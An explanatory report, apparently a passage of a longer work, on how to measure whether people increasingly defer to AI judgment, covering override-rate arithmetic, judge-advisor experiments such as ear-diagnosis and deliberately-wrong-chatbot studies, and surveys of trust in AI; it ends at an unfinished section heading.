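# Measuring whether society increasingly defers to AI judgment

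## What deference to AI means and why counting agreement does not measure it

Deference to artificial intelligence (AI) means adopting an AI system's judgment in place of one's own because the AI gave it. It includes never forming a judgment because the AI's is already there. A doctor reading scans with software, a caseworker who sees a computed risk score next to a family's file, and someone asking a chatbot whether to quit a job could all defer. It is hard to establish whether they do so more often than a few years ago, because most records show what people decided and very few show what they would have decided without the AI.

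*Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) traces the idea of overreliance back to a 1997 typology by Parasuraman and Riley, who called excessive reliance on automation "misuse" and insufficient reliance "disuse". Kulveit and colleagues (2025) described a newer worry about whole societies, which they named gradual disempowerment. They argued that as AI systems displace people from roles in the economy and in culture, people may lose the ability to keep those institutions in line with human values. A steady rise in deference could be an early sign of this, so researchers who take the scenario seriously want a way to track it.

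### Use, trust, reliance, deference and delegation

Use means running an AI system for any purpose. Trust is a person's expectation that an AI will judge or act well, and researchers usually measure it by asking people. Reliance is behavior. A person relies on an AI when its output affects what they decide or do, whether or not they say they trust it. Deference is narrower than reliance. A lawyer who reads a chatbot's list of counterarguments and then makes up her own mind has relied on the chatbot, but she would be deferring to it if she dropped her own view of the case because the chatbot gave a different one. Delegation means handing an AI a task, including the choices it involves, before seeing the result.

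In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments and found that concepts and terms still vary between studies, with some researchers treating trust and reliance as near-synonyms. Three cases show why it helps to distinguish the two.

A radiologist reads an X-ray, sees no fracture and signs her report. Her hospital also runs an AI on every image, and it found no fracture either, but she never opened its output. The hospital's log contains an AI recommendation and a matching human decision. She did not rely on the AI or defer to it, yet her case raises the agreement rate as much as that of a colleague who glanced at the AI's output and signed without looking at the image. A third doctor forms her own view, finds that the AI agrees, and stops checking. She made the decision herself, but she may have taken less care over it. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*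 (2026) cites evidence that agreement with an AI's conclusion can reduce scrutiny of its reasoning.

People can defer to AI without trusting it. A patient who thinks chatbots make things up might still ask one about a rash, and do what it suggests, because his doctor has no appointment for three weeks. He would score low in any survey of trust. Students in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) found human teaching staff more credible than AI but went to the AI anyway, because it was available at all hours and nobody would judge them for asking. In a small experiment reported in *I know it's not right, but that's what it said to do*, Lit, Crowder and colleagues (2025) saw people carry out a chatbot's bad security advice despite their doubts about it. Ibrahim and colleagues list saving time and reducing workload among the reasons, besides trust, that people rely on a system.

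The last case is delegation. A manager sets up an AI to approve or refuse refund requests and never sees an individual decision. He has no opinion about any particular refund to keep or give up, and his override count is zero because he does not review the decisions, however good or bad they are. The AI may not have replaced his judgment, because if a clerk used to decide the refunds, the manager was already delegating and the AI replaced the clerk's judgment. Measures built around one person and one recommendation do not capture the delegation or whose judgment the AI replaced.

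### When deference is warranted

People often defer to doctors, lawyers and auditors, usually with good reason. In *Epistemic Deference to AI*, Lange (2025) asks when it is rational to defer to an AI in the same way. One answer, which Lange calls AI preemptionism, is that an AI's verdict should replace your own reasons on questions where its track record shows it is reliably better than you, because mixing in your reasons risks lowering your accuracy. Lange thinks this goes too far because AI systems tend to be opaque and show no hesitation, and a user may wrongly assume that the AI has already considered everything the user knows.

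Lange's alternative is to treat the AI's output as a weighty reason among others. The default on this view is still to defer to a system with a well-established advantage. A person should hold back or reconsider in four circumstances:

- the question lies outside the domain in which people have validated the system;
- there is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors;
- a comparably reliable human or AI disagrees;
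- the person has independent evidence that the AI plausibly did not consider.

Counting agreement often fails to distinguish the two policies. If one doctor replaces her own reasons with the AI's verdict, and another weighs the verdict against her own reasons and then follows it, the log shows both as agreeing with the AI.

Reliance on AI can also be graded in two ways, which Fok and Weld (2023) distinguish in *In Search of Verifiability*. Under outcome grading, following the AI is appropriate if the AI turned out to be right. Under strategy grading, it is appropriate if, at the time, one could expect the AI to do better than the person. In their example, a human is right 60% of the time and an AI 99.999% of the time. If the human is unsure and follows the AI on one of the rare occasions when it errs, that is a mistake under outcome grading, which seems wrong. They also imagine two loan applications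 with identical details and AI advice, where one borrower later defaults and the other repays. Under outcome grading, following the advice would be appropriate in one case and inappropriate in the other, though nobody could have told the two apart beforehand.

Deference is warranted when the AI is better at the task and the person has reason to think so. Someone who follows an excellent system while knowing nothing about its record defers without warrant, even if luck gives them a good result.

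Over-reliance is following AI output that is wrong or unsuited to the task. One common cause is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without looking for or weighing contrary evidence. But a person can have good reason to defer and still sometimes follow a wrong answer, so a count of wrong answers followed will include some warranted deference. To interpret that count, researchers need to know how often the AI errs and how well the person would have done without it.

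### Does more use mean less power?

The forum post *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* objects to tracking disempowerment through adoption figures because many people would see rising AI use as good news. If everyone has an AI write all their code, they may simply be getting a lot of valuable work done. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, partly agree, since they don't consider deference or the loss of a skill disempowering in itself. A sailor who forgets how to navigate by the stars but has GPS has lost little that matters. They count a person as disempowered in a given situation to the extent that the person's beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgments are not authentically their own, or their actions do not fit their values.

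Some people report feeling empowered by AI. In *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (2026), Beacock, Xu and colleagues followed 51 daily chatbot users in the United States, Germany and Singapore through diaries, interviews and home visits in 2025. Many said they felt more able to shape their lives. One parent had used AI to learn enough about autism services to judge whether clinicians were worth their fees. In a 2026 Gallup survey, 46% of Americans who had used AI for health care information felt more confident talking to a provider as a result. But *More Americans using AI for health advice but trust remains low* (2026) reports that 14% of recent users in the same survey had skipped a doctor's visit after getting such information. Adoption figures include both groups as users, and some people may belong to both.

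Feeling capable is weak evidence of being capable. Beacock and colleagues, whose work Google funded, warn that some of the gains may be illusory or may reduce people's ability later. They recruited keen users and relied largely on self-reports. They also found that participants with little confidence in their own judgment often deferred more to the AI, even when they felt more capable overall.

*A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* offers three kinds of evidence that could separate the two: whether people can predict what the system will do, whether they report a loss of power, and whether they catch bad cases deliberately planted in their work. The planted cases look the most useful, because a person who approves everything will approve those too. But a commenter on the post points out that testers will plant the failures they can easily imagine, and that an overseer who spots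 a problem may still say nothing for fear of liability. Sharma and colleagues' definition suggests also checking whether people later regret what they did on an AI's advice or disown it as not really theirs. An adoption count provides none of this evidence. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) notes that Kulveit and colleagues list distinguishing beneficial augmentation from the displacement of human influence among their research priorities.

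### Why overrides can fall while deference stays the same

The override rate is the obvious statistic for measuring deference when an AI makes recommendations and a human has the final say. It is the share of recommendations that the human does not follow. A drop in this rate year after year would not, as a matter of arithmetic, show that people are deferring more.

Suppose a doctor answers 1,000 yes/no questions. For each she writes down her own answer, then sees the AI's, then decides. The two answers differ in 380 cases, and in 190 of those she keeps her own. The disagreement rate, the share of all cases in which her independent judgment differs from the AI's, is 380/1,000, or 38%. The retention rate, the share of those disagreements in which she keeps her judgment, is 190/380, or 50%. Her override rate is 190/1,000, or 19%. The 380 cancels, which gives the general relation:

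**override rate = disagreement rate × retention rate**

(This ignores the presumably rare cases where the doctor first agrees with the AI and then changes her mind.) Only the retention rate reflects what the doctor does when the AI contradicts her. The disagreement rate depends on how accurate each of them is and whether they make mistakes on the same cases.

In *Beyond accuracy*, Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020) compared image-recognition systems with human observers and gave a formula for how often two judges would agree by chance. If one judge is right with probability *p* and the other with probability *q*, and their errors are independent, both are right with probability *pq* and both are wrong with probability (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*). On a yes/no question, two wrong answers are the same answer, so the judges agree with probability *pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*) and disagree with probability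 *p* + *q* − 2*pq*.

Let the human be right 80% of the time throughout, while the AI improves from 70% to 90%. Retention stays at 50%.

| | AI right 70% of the time | AI right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 56% | 72% |
| Both wrong | 6% | 2% |
| Disagreement rate | 38% | 26% |
| Retention rate (share of disagreements) | 50% | 50% |
| Override rate (share of all recommendations) | 19% | 13% |

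Overrides fall by almost a third, although the human's readiness to give way has not changed. If the AI had stayed at 70%, a fall in retention from 50% to about 34% would have produced the same 13%, so the override rate alone cannot distinguish the two cases. The override rate can also rise when the human defers more, which would wrongly suggest growing independence. If harder cases push disagreement from 26% to 38% while retention drops from 50% to 40%, overrides rise from 13% to about 15%.

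Suppose the human in the example keeps her own answer in a random half of the disagreements. With the weaker AI she is right 75% of the time, which is worse than the 80% she would get alone. With the stronger one she is right 85% of the time, which is better than she would do alone but worse than the AI's 90%. By Fok and Weld's strategy-graded standard, the same behavior is too much deference to the weaker AI and too little to the stronger one. The share of recommendations people follow also doesn't measure how well they choose which ones to follow. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) considers an AI that is right 66.7% of the time and that people follow 66.7% of the time. Joint accuracy is 100% if every override corrects an error, but 33.3% if every override discards a right answer.

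The worked example assumes that human and AI errors are independent, which is a simplification. People and machines both tend to make mistakes on hard cases, and *LAION-C* (2025) found more overlap than chance between human and machine errors in image recognition, with scores from 0.15 to 0.45 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. An overlap of 0.3 in the worked example would lower disagreement from 38% to about 27% with the weaker AI, and from 26% to about 18% with the stronger. People would still disagree less with the stronger AI. Overlapping errors also give the override rate another way to drift, because people would disagree less often with an AI whose mistakes came to resemble human ones, even if it were no more accurate.

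Correcting for chance agreement does not turn the count into a measure of deference. Some correction is needed, since *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) calculates that two independent judges who are each right 95% of the time will agree in 90.5% of cases. But the usual correction, a statistic called Cohen's kappa, still depends partly on how accurate the two judges are, as *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) explains, and is undefined when both are perfect. A more basic problem is that the correction requires two independent judgments, and a hospital log usually contains only one, plus a final decision that the doctor made after seeing that judgment.

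To collect the missing judgment, *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends making people commit to an answer before they see the AI's, and auditing a sample of agreements for rubber-stamping. Once the first answer is recorded, retention is easy to compute. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) defines "reliance level" as the probability of choosing the AI's answer when it differs from the person's own. For yes/no questions, this is one minus the retention rate. Experimenters also report a switch fraction, the share of decisions a person changes to match the AI. For numerical estimates, they report the weight of advice, which is how far the estimate moves toward the AI's on a scale from 0 to 1. Reports of the switch fraction should state the denominator, because in the worked example it stays at 50% of disagreements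 but falls from 19% to 13% of all decisions.

Asking people for a first answer, though, makes them form a judgment, so it prevents them from deferring without forming one. Guo and colleagues assume that the person already has a prediction and consults the AI before deciding, which excludes cases like the refund manager's. Participants in such experiments also often differ from the professionals whose overrides hospitals and courts record. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used novices.

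### Judging an indicator

An indicator of deference is valid to the degree that it changes when deference changes and otherwise stays the same. The override rate in the worked example fails the second condition because it changes even when deference does not. An indicator is reliable to the degree that it gives the same reading when the thing it measures has not changed. A survey question whose results jump after a small change of wording has low reliability. An indicator can be reliable without being valid, as when it precisely counts the wrong thing. Plausible substitutes for the real quantity often fail. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) observed 36 people overseeing AI agents, which are systems that carry out multi-step tasks by themselves. It found that neither how busy the overseers were, nor how confident they were, nor whether the final result was correct showed whether they were truly overseeing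 the work. Participants ran tests and inspected outputs without producing the evidence that would have exposed the hidden defect.

Measures of deference can also differ in timing. A leading indicator moves before the change of interest, a coincident indicator moves with it, and a lagging indicator moves afterwards. For example, people might stop opening the documents behind an AI's summary before they stop contradicting the summary, and the harm from errors they missed might surface only years later. Researchers need a long enough series to test statistically whether a measure leads.

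Two questions therefore apply to every candidate measure, from experiments and surveys to override logs and chatbot records: what besides deference could change it, and does it change early enough for anyone to act?

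## Experiments that measure how far AI advice changes a decision

Psychologists have a standard procedure for recording what a person thinks before an AI's answer can influence them, the judge-advisor design. The participant is the judge, the AI is the advisor, and each case has three steps:

1. The participant studies the case and commits to a first answer.
2. The experimenter shows the AI's advice.
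3. The participant gives a final answer, which can be the first one again.

Little besides the advice comes between a participant's first and final answers, so a change is fairly good evidence that the advice caused it. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 collected a first answer before showing the advice. Four, some of them parts of larger studies, showed the advice together with the case. That is closer to the way many AI products work, but it leaves no first answer to compare with the final one.

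### What the formulas can detect

When the answers are numbers, researchers calculate the weight of advice:

**weight of advice = (final − initial) / (advice − initial)**

Suppose someone guesses that a repair will cost $100, the AI estimates $200, and the person settles on $160. The weight of advice is (160 − 100) / (200 − 100) = 0.6, meaning the person moved 60% of the way to the AI's figure. If the person had gone down to $80, the result would be −0.2. The formula is undefined when the advice equals the first answer. Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues, in *Under what influence*, list a version that uses absolute distances, which would turn −0.2 into 0.2 and make someone who moved away from the advice look like someone who followed it a little. A group average of 0.5 could mean that everyone moved halfway to the AI's figure and nobody replaced their own judgment with the AI's, or that half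 the group did replace theirs and the other half ignored the advice.

For yes/no and multiple-choice questions, the usual measure is the switch fraction, which is how often people switch to the AI's answer. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) counts switches as a share of cases where the person's first answer differed from the AI's, while Raees and Papangelis describe the measure as a percentage of decisions.

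The weight of advice and the switch fraction cannot detect over-reliance, because neither formula includes the correct answer. The over-reliance rate is the share of the AI's wrong recommendations that people repeat in their final answers. But it also counts people who had made the same mistake before they saw the advice, whom the AI did not mislead.

In 2023 Schemmer and colleagues proposed two measures that avoid this problem, and *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) reproduces their definitions:

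- **Relative AI reliance:** among cases where the first answer was wrong and the advice was right, the share in which the person switched to the right answer.
- **Relative self-reliance:** among cases where the first answer was right and the advice was wrong, the share in which the person kept the right answer.

Low relative self-reliance indicates over-reliance, because one minus this figure is the share of right answers that people gave up after bad advice. Low relative AI reliance indicates that people ignored good advice. Researchers need both figures because an average of the two can't distinguish someone who always switches to the AI's answer from someone who never does. The person who always switches scores 1 on relative AI reliance and 0 on relative self-reliance, the person who never switches scores the reverse, and both average 0.5.

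### Thirteen clinicians and 499 disagreements

A study of ear diagnosis shows how much the choice of denominator matters. Yi, Chae and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, asked three professors, five senior residents and five junior residents at a hospital in Seoul to diagnose 100 photographs of eardrums. The main question was whether each ear had a chronic middle ear infection, fluid behind the eardrum, or neither. Three months later, the same clinicians saw the photographs in a new order, this time with an AI's diagnosis but no explanation or confidence rating. The AI's diagnosis was correct on the main question for 95 of the 100 photographs.

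Thirteen clinicians each read 100 images, making 1,300 assessments. The clinician's first diagnosis differed from the AI's in 499 assessments, and the second diagnosis matched the AI's in 395 of those.

| | Professors | Senior residents | Junior residents | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assessments | 300 | 500 | 500 | 1,300 |
| First diagnosis differed from the AI's | 76 | 187 | 236 | 499 |
| Clinician then accepted the AI's diagnosis | 50 | 157 | 188 | 395 |
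| Accepted, as a share of disagreements | 65.8% | 84.0% | 79.7% | 79.2% |
| Accepted, as a share of all assessments | 16.7% | 31.4% | 37.6% | 30.4% |
| Accepted diagnoses that were right | 96.0% | 96.8% | 95.2% | 95.9% |

When they disagreed with the AI, senior residents changed their answers more often than juniors did, and this comparison is the relevant one for readiness to defer. Juniors changed their answers in a larger share of all assessments, because their first answers were worse and they disagreed with the AI more often.

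The switch fraction of 79.2% is less alarming given the AI's accuracy. Of the 395 recommendations that clinicians accepted, 379 were right. When clinicians rejected the AI's diagnosis, their final answer was right only 31.7% of the time, and for junior residents only 16.7%. Final accuracy across all assessments was about 90%, and the clinicians would have done better on these images if they had copied the AI every time.

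Over-reliance can look negligible or substantial depending on the denominator. The AI erred on five images, so the 13 clinicians received 65 wrong recommendations. They switched from a different diagnosis to a wrong AI diagnosis 16 times, which is 4% of all the recommendations they accepted but 25% of the wrong ones they received. The published counts also imply that relative AI reliance was about 85% and relative self-reliance was between 68% and 72%. When a clinician had been right and the AI was wrong, the clinician therefore abandoned the right diagnosis about three times in ten, though this estimate is based on fewer than 50 cases.

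The study's three-month gap between sessions is an important departure from the standard design. In 33 cases a clinician's first diagnosis was right, the AI agreed with it, and the clinician still changed it to a wrong one. Yi and colleagues attribute these changes to the clinicians' own inconsistency over time. No group read the images twice without the AI, so some of the 395 switches might have happened anyway. The median reading took three seconds in both sessions, and Yi and colleagues did not examine how, if at all, clinicians weighed the AI's diagnosis.

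### Experiments with deliberately wrong advice

An accurate AI rarely gives the wrong answers that reveal over-reliance, so some experimenters make the AI wrong on purpose. *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports three such experiments with 1,372 participants in total. The experiments used seven questions adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

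Participants with AI access could choose whether to open a chatbot, OpenAI's GPT-4o, beside each question. Hidden instructions made it randomly give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short rationale. In the first experiment, 121 people worked without the chatbot and 238 had access to it. Those with access opened it on slightly more than half the questions.

| First experiment | No AI | AI gave right answers | AI gave wrong answers |
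|---|---|---|---|
| Participants' accuracy, whether or not they opened the chatbot | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| Followed the AI, among questions where they opened the chatbot | – | 92.7% | 79.8% |

Participants with the chatbot were more confident in their answers than those without it (77% versus 65%), even though about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong. Shaw and Nave call this pattern "cognitive surrender", which means adopting an AI's output with minimal scrutiny.

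The 79.8% overstates how many people the chatbot misled. Shaw and Nave did not collect a first answer before each consultation, and the chatbot's wrong answer was one that many people reach unaided, so some participants who "followed" it would have given the same answer alone. The comparison between randomly assigned groups is a better guide. Wrong advice lowered accuracy by 14.3 percentage points across all questions, including those where participants did not open the chatbot. If an unopened chatbot had no effect, the loss where people did open it was about 27 points (14.3 divided by 0.528, the share of wrong-advice questions on which they opened it). That is a large effect, but far smaller than 79.8% suggests. The data also do not justify the word "surrender", because a participant who read the rationale carefully and found it convincing is counted the same as one who pasted in the answer.

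Not asking people for a first answer has an advantage, though, because they can then defer without forming their own judgment. In *Do Students Rely on AI?*, Zheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) make a similar point about education, where a student may go to the chatbot because she has no answer yet. They studied 315 conversations between students and ChatGPT during course quizzes in 2023. Instead of a first answer, they recorded whether the AI was right, whether its reply was relevant, whether the student adopted it and whether the student's final answer was right. They found low reliance overall, but few students knew the tool well at the time.

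In the third experiment, Shaw and Nave paid some participants 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer and told them after every question whether they were right. Among people who opened the chatbot, this raised the share who rejected wrong advice from 20.0% to 42.3%. Participants given pay and feedback also followed right advice slightly more often, so they had become more selective and not just more suspicious. The experiment changed pay and feedback together, so it cannot separate their effects. In the second experiment, a 30-second time limit lowered accuracy but hardly changed how often people followed wrong advice (72.3%, against 74.6% without the limit).

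### Explanations that make wrong advice more convincing

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) used skin images to test whether explanations help people catch an AI's mistakes. *Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026, and Digital Health Insights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) gives the same main figures for the published version.

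In the first part, 623 people without medical training each looked at 12 images and decided whether a mark was a harmless mole or melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. The AI was right on ten of the images and wrong on two. Some participants saw only its verdict and confidence. Others also saw a heat map of the relevant areas, similar images, or a written explanation from a large language model. Overall, the AI raised accuracy from 69.7% to 75.8%. Among participants who saw only the verdict and confidence, accuracy rose by 8.6 points when the AI was right and fell by 14.6 points when it was wrong. With the written explanation, the gain was 13.4 points and the loss 21.1. The explanation made people follow the AI more whether it was right or wrong, and did not help them tell when it was wrong.

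In the second part, 153 primary care physicians named the most likely diagnosis for images of a wider range of skin conditions. The AI's help improved their accuracy a great deal, and its wrong suggestions had almost no effect on their accuracy. Xu and colleagues conclude that expertise protected the physicians. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an account from the lead researcher's department, Columbia DBMI, makes a slightly weaker claim, that the effect fades with clinical training "sharply, though not completely".

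Part of this result may have a simpler explanation. Without the AI, the physicians' first-choice diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time, so their accuracy could not fall far however much they deferred. Each physician saw two or three wrong suggestions, so by a rough calculation only about one in four had any right answer that the AI could lead them to abandon. Relative self-reliance would avoid this problem because it counts only cases in which the first answer was right. The comparison with 320 medical students who did the same task is better evidence for the role of expertise, since more of the students were what Xu and colleagues call "deferential".

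Participants can get that label by chance. The study counts them as deferential if they got an image right only when the AI did, and most saw only about two wrong suggestions. A lay participant who ignored the AI and was right 70% of the time would miss both of those images about 9% of the time and be labeled deferential. Less accurate participants would be mislabeled this way more often, which may explain some of the study's finding that deferential people had lower accuracy to begin with.

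Xu and colleagues also had half the participants answer before seeing the AI's suggestion and half see the suggestion first. Final accuracy was about the same, but seeing the suggestion first tended to increase the share of deferential participants. The increase was 19 percentage points among physicians who got written explanations. Among lay people it averaged 8.4 points and was not statistically significant after adjustment. If the pattern holds, the judge-advisor design, in which participants answer first, reduces deference, and its results will understate deference wherever an AI's answer is on the screen from the start.

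### Why the older experiments do not form a trend

Discussions of whether people take advice from algorithms often cite two earlier findings. In 2015 Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey described "algorithm aversion", in which people who saw an algorithm make a mistake often avoided it afterwards. In 2019 Logg, Minson and Moore described "algorithm appreciation", in which people frequently preferred an algorithm's judgment to a human's on structured tasks. The order of these two findings and Shaw and Nave's later result is not enough to show that society is moving from aversion through appreciation to surrender.

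The experiments differ in task, participants, advisor and measure, so a difference between earlier and later results cannot show that people changed. The first finding concerns people who have just watched an algorithm fail, and the second concerns a choice between two sources of advice. Both could have been true in the same year, and both could be true now. Shaw and Nave's participants used a chatbot that explained its answers in conversation, a different kind of advisor from a forecasting formula.

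### Repeating one test every year

Researchers could measure whether people increasingly defer to AI by giving the same test to comparable groups every year, but hardly any such data exist. Raees and Papangelis note that researchers have rarely studied how reliance develops over time and still disagree about which measures to use. Most of the experiments they reviewed date from 2023 to 2025, and the two relative measures are only three years old.

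Shaw and Nave's three experiments come close to a repeated test, since each included a group that had the chatbot but no time limits, payment for correct answers or feedback. When people in these groups opened the chatbot, they rejected wrong advice 20.2%, 25.4% and 20.0% of the time and followed correct advice 92.7%, 80.3% and 87.6% of the time. The experiments differed in how they recruited people and in smaller points of procedure. If those differences and chance can together move a result by five to twelve points, an annual series of such experiments would need very stable methods before anyone could interpret a five-point change as a change in society.

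The list of things to hold constant is long:

- the difficulty of the questions, and how well people answer them unaided;
- how often the AI is wrong, and on which questions;
- the wording and layout of the advice, including any explanation;
- whether people answer before or after they see it;
- pay, feedback and time limits;
- the mix of participants by age, education and experience with AI.

The same questions are hard to reuse every year because people learn them. *Investigating an alternate form of the cognitive reflection test* points out that the bat-and-ball puzzle has appeared in a bestselling book and in newspapers, so many potential participants already know it. A test could replace some questions each year and keep others to link one year's results to the next, as examination boards do. The group without AI is also hard to keep unaided, since online participants can open a chatbot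 in a second window. Shaw and Nave told their participants not to use outside help. If more people in this group use a chatbot anyway each year, the measured effect of the AI will shrink while real reliance grows, because fewer of them will be working unaided.

The advice is even harder to hold constant. Old advice would soon look dated compared with the systems people use every day, but a current system would differ from last year's in accuracy and style, and Xu and colleagues showed that a written explanation alone can add several points to the damage from wrong advice. A good test would use both advice frozen in the first year and advice from a current system made to err at a fixed rate. If people switched to the AI's answer more often over the years with both, they had probably become more willing to defer to AI. If they did so only with the current system, its advice had probably become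 more persuasive. A third group could see the frozen advice attributed to a human expert, to check whether people had become more open to advice of every kind.

Such a test would need many cases in which the person was right and the AI was wrong. Researchers would need about 1,370 of them each year to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in relative self-reliance from 70% to 65% at the usual 5% significance level. The ear study's 1,300 assessments contained fewer than 50. If the AI were wrong half the time and the questions were as hard as Shaw and Nave's, about 850 people answering seven questions each would supply enough cases, though somewhat more people would be needed because one person's answers tend to resemble each other. A study of that size is affordable, but an AI that is wrong half the time is unlike the products people use, and participants who notice the errors will trust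 it less than they trust those products.

Low stakes are the limitation of these experiments that better design can do least to fix. Raees and Papangelis cite evidence that people over-rely less when a right answer is worth much more to them, as when they are checking an email to their boss rather than judging the tone of a tweet. In Shaw and Nave's experiment, twenty cents and some feedback doubled the rejection of wrong advice, so the level of deference in a laboratory is weak evidence of the level in a clinic or a bank. A rise from year to year under fixed conditions would be more informative, but it would show only how people respond to advice they are given. It could miss people consulting AI about more of their decisions or no longer looking at the results.

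## Surveys of trust in AI and of acting on its advice

Researchers can use surveys to ask people whether they consult an AI at all and what they do with its answers, both of which experiments leave out. But the polls that newspapers report as measuring "trust in AI" cover several different things.

Some surveys ask about general trust, either in AI or in the firms behind it. The polling company Ipsos asks people whether they agree or disagree that they trust AI not to discriminate against any group (Stanford HAI, *2026 AI Index report*, 2026). *AI Trust Report 2026*, from the pollster Morning Consult, measures trust by asking whether people trust a given AI brand to do the right thing (Laughlin, 2026). Neither question measures whether people follow a chatbot's advice.

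Other pollsters ask people to compare their trust in AI with their trust in a family doctor or an elected representative. These questions come closer to measuring deference, because a person who defers to AI has often stopped deferring to someone else. Still others ask whether people have acted on an AI's advice, and a few ask whether they checked it.

A question about acting on advice without checking it comes closest to measuring deference, because it concerns something the person did. It still counts some people who did not defer, such as a woman who had already decided to refinance her mortgage when a chatbot told her she should. A better question would be what the person did the last time an AI's answer differed from their own view. The responses would give a self-reported retention rate. Researchers would also need to ask whether people had a view before consulting the AI, since those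 who never form one have no disagreement to remember. None of the surveys described below includes either question.

### Use has risen while general attitudes have worsened

Much of the recent American evidence on AI use comes from *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 5,119 adults conducted in February 2026. *Americans are increasingly using AI bots* (ABC News, 2026) summarizes polls by KFF, a health policy organization, on people who turn to AI for health information. The Reuters Institute, which studies journalism, has figures on weekly use of generative AI in six countries, and the University of Oxford reports the institute's 2026 results on chatbots as a news source.

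Pew Research Center asked 3,488 US adults in June 2026 whether the growing use of AI in daily life made them more concerned or more excited. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) covers whether people think AI does more harm than good and whether they trust businesses to use it responsibly.

| Measure | Earlier | Latest | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| US adults who use chatbots | 33% (2024) | 49% (2026) | Gottfried and colleagues |
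| Americans who use AI for health information at least monthly | 17% (2024) | 29% (2026) | ABC News |
| People in six countries who use generative AI weekly | 18% (2024) | 34% (2025) | Reuters Institute |
| People worldwide who use chatbots for news weekly | 7% (2025) | 10% (2026) | University of Oxford |
| US adults more concerned than excited about AI | 37% (2021) | 52% (2026) | Pew Research Center |
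| Americans who think AI does more harm than good | 31% (2025) | 39% (2026) | Gallup |
| Americans who trust businesses to use AI responsibly | 31% (2025) | 27% (2026) | Gallup |

There are exceptions to both trends. Press Gazette notes that the use of chatbots for news is not rising in the UK and the US. Gallup's harm figure was already 40% in 2023, so the 2026 result reversed an improvement, and trust in businesses is still slightly above its 2023 and 2024 levels. Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026), which covers five annual waves, shows that opinion has hardly changed since a jump between 2022 and 2023. But no series in the table shows general attitudes improving as use grew.

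These attitude questions concern society, jobs and companies. Few pollsters have been asking for long whether people trust the answers AI gives them, but the closest evidence in Gallup's survey suggests that confidence in those answers has grown. Between 2023 and 2026, the share of Americans who said AI gives worse advice than people fell by five points for medical advice and six for financial advice. Most of those who changed their view now think AI does about as well as people. Someone can consistently believe that AI companies are irresponsible and that their chatbots give decent medical advice, and the second belief is the better reason to defer. So although use has risen and general trust has not, people don't necessarily have less confidence in the answers.

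General attitudes would also have been a poor early warning of changes in AI use. Concern rose after 2021, but use did not fall. Attitudes don't match use across age groups either. Gottfried and colleagues found that 57% of adults under 50 used ChatGPT, against 28% of older adults, yet those under 30 were the most likely to expect AI to harm society.

### AI compared with doctors, financial advisors and politicians

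The Global Pulse is a set of survey indicators from the Collective Intelligence Project, an organization that studies how the public can shape AI. Every two months, the organization asks people in many countries how much they trust various parties to act in their best interest (Jackson, *Introducing the Global Pulse Indicators*). Chatbots came second, behind family doctors and ahead of faith leaders, civil servants and elected representatives.

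That ranking depends on who else is on the list. In the Collective Intelligence Project's *A global snapshot of trust and AI*, which covers rounds of about 1,000 people each between March and August 2025, public research institutions also rank above chatbots. Chatbots can also rise in the ranking because people trust politicians less, even if nobody trusts chatbots more. To track deference, analysts would need the chatbots' trust score as well as their rank. In the project's *How the World Lives with AI*, a summary of seven rounds, 55% of people trusted chatbots and about 34% trusted the companies that make them.

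"Act in your best interest" is mainly a question about motives, and people can trust someone's motives without deferring to their judgment. Another question from the same project, whether AI could make better decisions on your behalf than your government representatives, is closer to deference. In the summary, 37% agreed. Jackson reports that only 29% said no to a similar question, whether they trusted AI more than their representatives. If the two results are comparable, about a third of people took neither side, and a journalist could accurately report either that few people disagree or that most people do not agree. The snapshot describes agreement as rising slightly with each round in 2025.

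People rate AI much lower when asked about its expertise. Kemp, in *Where Americans and Canadians Turn for Financial Guidance*, describes a 2026 Gallup study with the investment firm Edward Jones. In the United States, 79% of adults had at least some confidence in financial advisors' expertise. No more than three in ten had at least some confidence in AI's expertise, and 3% had a great deal. Yet of the three-quarters of American adults who had sought financial guidance in the past year, 18% had asked an AI, which is about 13% or 14% of all adults.

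Cost and access may explain some of this use better than trust does. Among people seeking guidance, Kemp found that 21% of those under financial stress had used AI, compared with 15% of those whose finances supported the life they wanted. Only 14% of the stressed group had worked with a professional advisor, compared with 60% of the other group.

The 18% probably leaves out some AI advice, because a person who reads an AI summary about pensions above their search results may well report it as internet research. People's own internet research was by far the most common source, at 73%, and 60% of the adults Gottfried and colleagues surveyed said they read these summaries.

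The financial survey's 2026 figure is a first reading, so it doesn't show a trend. Gallup asked 2,036 Americans about financial advice in April 2025 and offered ten sources, but AI was not among those that ThinkAdvisor (2025) lists.

### Does stated trust predict deference?

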